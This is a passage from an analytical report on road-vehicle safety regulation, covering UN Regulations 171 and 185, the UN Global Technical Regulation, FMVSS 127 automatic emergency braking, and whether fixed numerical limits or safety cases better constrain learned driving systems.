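A is the time before the other driver starts to brake, which is 0.4 seconds if the full width of the approaching vehicle has been detected for at least a second, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The last term leaves a final gap of one second's travel. With A at 0.4 seconds, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs a gap of 3.3 + 11.6 + 27.8 = 42.7 metres if the other vehicle is approaching at 130 km/h. If the system detects no vehicle, it must assume one is approaching at the edge of its sensor range, at the legal maximum or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. A car whose sensors reach only 40 metres behind it therefore can't change lanes at 100 km/h where the assumed speed is 130 km/h, however good its driving model is.

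UNECE uses three strengths of wording. "Shall" marks a requirement that the system must always meet, "shall aim to" allows for circumstances that make success impossible, and "shall be designed to" marks requirements that are easier to check by examining the design. The speed rules allow for failure in determining the speed limit ("shall aim to"), but not in keeping the car from exceeding the maximum speed once it is set ("shall"). UNECE also accepts that a system may be unable to comply fully with traffic law, because the rules are complex and vary between countries, and relies on the driver to comply where the system cannot.

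A precise limit can still be lenient. If a driver looks away, the system has up to 5 seconds to give the first warning, another 3 to escalate it and another 10 to begin a safe stop. A car at 30 m/s covers 540 metres in those 18 seconds. The operator in the Tempe crash looked up about a second before impact, so a warning after 5 seconds would probably have come too late to help her.

Regulation 171 does protect one separate safety function, automatic emergency braking. The car must have it, and an active driver-assistance system must not switch it off or suppress it. Uber would have broken this rule by disabling Volvo's City Safety if the rule had applied to test cars in Arizona. But the regulation doesn't require engineers to code the braking function by hand.

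### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN has prepared two texts with similar technical content for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision. They differ in legal force and in the countries they are meant for, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

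The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). UN News expected them to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the binding regulation is still a draft. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to it. The draft will be adopted as Regulation 185 and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The template has no direct force, and Canada, for example, still has to write it into its own standards (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

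Both texts require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must obey traffic law, avoid collisions and have a safe fallback. The maker supports its claims with a safety case, tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and reports on its performance after sale. The drafting group's co-chair said the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A maker could therefore get a wholly learned driver approved if the authority accepts the evidence.

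China's delegate told a UN meeting that its national rule would follow the template but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft, published in June, would replace a voluntary standard with a mandatory one that includes test methods. The EU already has binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

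### The US rule on emergency braking

In May 2024 NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the requirements. A car has to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also has to brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

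Most new cars had some form of emergency braking before any law required it. In 2016, 20 carmakers agreed with NHTSA to make it standard on 95 percent of passenger vehicles by the end of the 2023 model year, but the agreement set no performance standards (Krisher and Khalil, *US safety agency to require automatic emergency braking on new vehicles*, Associated Press). By May 2023, about 90 percent of new vehicles had such a system, but only 65 percent met the test procedures in the government's safety ratings (Axios, *U.S. to require high-speed crash-avoidance tech on new cars*, 2023).

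The law's higher standard has proved difficult to meet. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop from 31 mph and 62 metres from 62 mph, so at the higher speed its sensors have to recognise an obstacle more than three times as far away. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline remains law until NHTSA finalises the change, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the extension as already granted.

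FMVSS 127 specifies what the car must do in a test, but not how its software must work. Tesla already credits its end-to-end system with enabling some emergency braking, so the mandate may preserve emergency braking even as learned components replace more of the code behind it. A learned system might also do well in the published tests but poorly in situations they don't cover.

### Driverless cars and US federal standards

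The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up work on the first such standard (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). At that pace, binding requirements are unlikely before about 2029.

NHTSA has to meet what it calls the "strict objectivity requirements" of US vehicle law. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a standard needs tests that give the same result whoever runs them. A safety case fits poorly into this system because an assessor has to judge whether its argument is convincing. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has nevertheless called for mandatory safety management systems, which would add checks on how a company manages risk (Holland & Knight, 2026).

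The main texts have very different legal force:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Voluntary, though some regulators treat it as good practice | Protection separate from control |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary | A filter around an unverified function |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | An argument, with evidence, that risk is acceptable |
| UN Regulation 171 | Binding in countries that apply it | Numerical limits, driver monitoring and emergency braking |
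| UN Regulation 185 | Draft | Safety case and monitoring after sale |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Adopted, but needs national legislation | Safety case and monitoring after sale |
| Chinese standard for automated driving | Draft, with a proposed start of 1 July 2027 | Safety requirements and test methods |
| FMVSS 127 | Binding, with compliance due in 2029 | Emergency braking that passes set tests |
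| US standards for automated driving | In preparation | Not yet settled |

### Fixed limits or evidence of performance

Outsiders can check a fixed limit without trusting the maker. An inspector with an accelerometer can measure sideways jerk and compare it with the 5 m/s³ limit, whatever software is steering. Checking that a car matches a careful human driver is much harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it takes more than 30 million miles of driving to show that a car matches human drivers on fatal accidents, and a newly retrained model has driven none. An authority therefore has to rely heavily on the maker's simulations and on its own ability to find weaknesses in them.

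The best argument against fixed limits is that they can outlast the technology they were written for. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one such case. US law requires a foot pedal for the brakes, which makes little sense in a car without a driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal for such cars but keeping the existing stopping distances, measured from the moment the computer sends the braking command. The stopping distances were still useful, and only the requirement to meet them with a pedal had become obsolete. Krisher and Khalil report that NHTSA had long avoided regulating driving electronics because the technology would change while it was writing the rules.

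Regulators can also plan for revision. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, originally capped the speed at 60 km/h "in a first step" (text reproduced by MarkLines). Regulation 171 left numbered sections blank for future rules on hands-off driving, and the United Nations (2025) has since given notice of amendments. Makers can seek exemptions, as Tesla has in Europe and the robotaxi company Zoox has in the United States. NHTSA is allowing Zoox up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

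A badly chosen mandate can impose false interventions on everyone. Truckers told US regulators that existing emergency braking systems reacted to guardrails and the shadows of overpasses, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked with nothing in the road, in some cases stopping completely in a travel lane.

Regulators have the same difficulty defining concepts as engineers do when they write them into code. During work on Regulation 185, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a later meeting. A safety case leaves more room for judgement than a definition that has to cover every creature.

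An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA proposes combining the two approaches. It argues that US standards should test both how well a robotaxi drives and whether it recognises an unusual situation, takes a safe default action and lets an authorised person intervene. Regulators wouldn't need to read the code. Such a test would favour designs with a reliable fallback, whether hand-coded or learned.

### How much an outside demand preserves

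American regulators got Tesla to restore complete stops at stop signs, but only as trained behaviour, not as a hand-coded rule. Germany got an explicit cap on speeding. A numerical speed limit is easier to require than a complete stop at every sign, because the car may not recognise every sign.

Some companies have also kept safety constraints in code without a legal duty to do so. Comma chose to base openpilot's firmware limits on ISO standards, and Waymo built its checking layer before any federal standard for automated driving existed.

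None of the standards discussed here covers chess engines or ordinary speech synthesisers, so Stockfish's maintainers could delete the classical evaluation, and Alibaba's engineers could delete the text normaliser, without presenting a safety case. Safety regulators would have had little reason to protect most of what they removed, because it consisted of competence rules.
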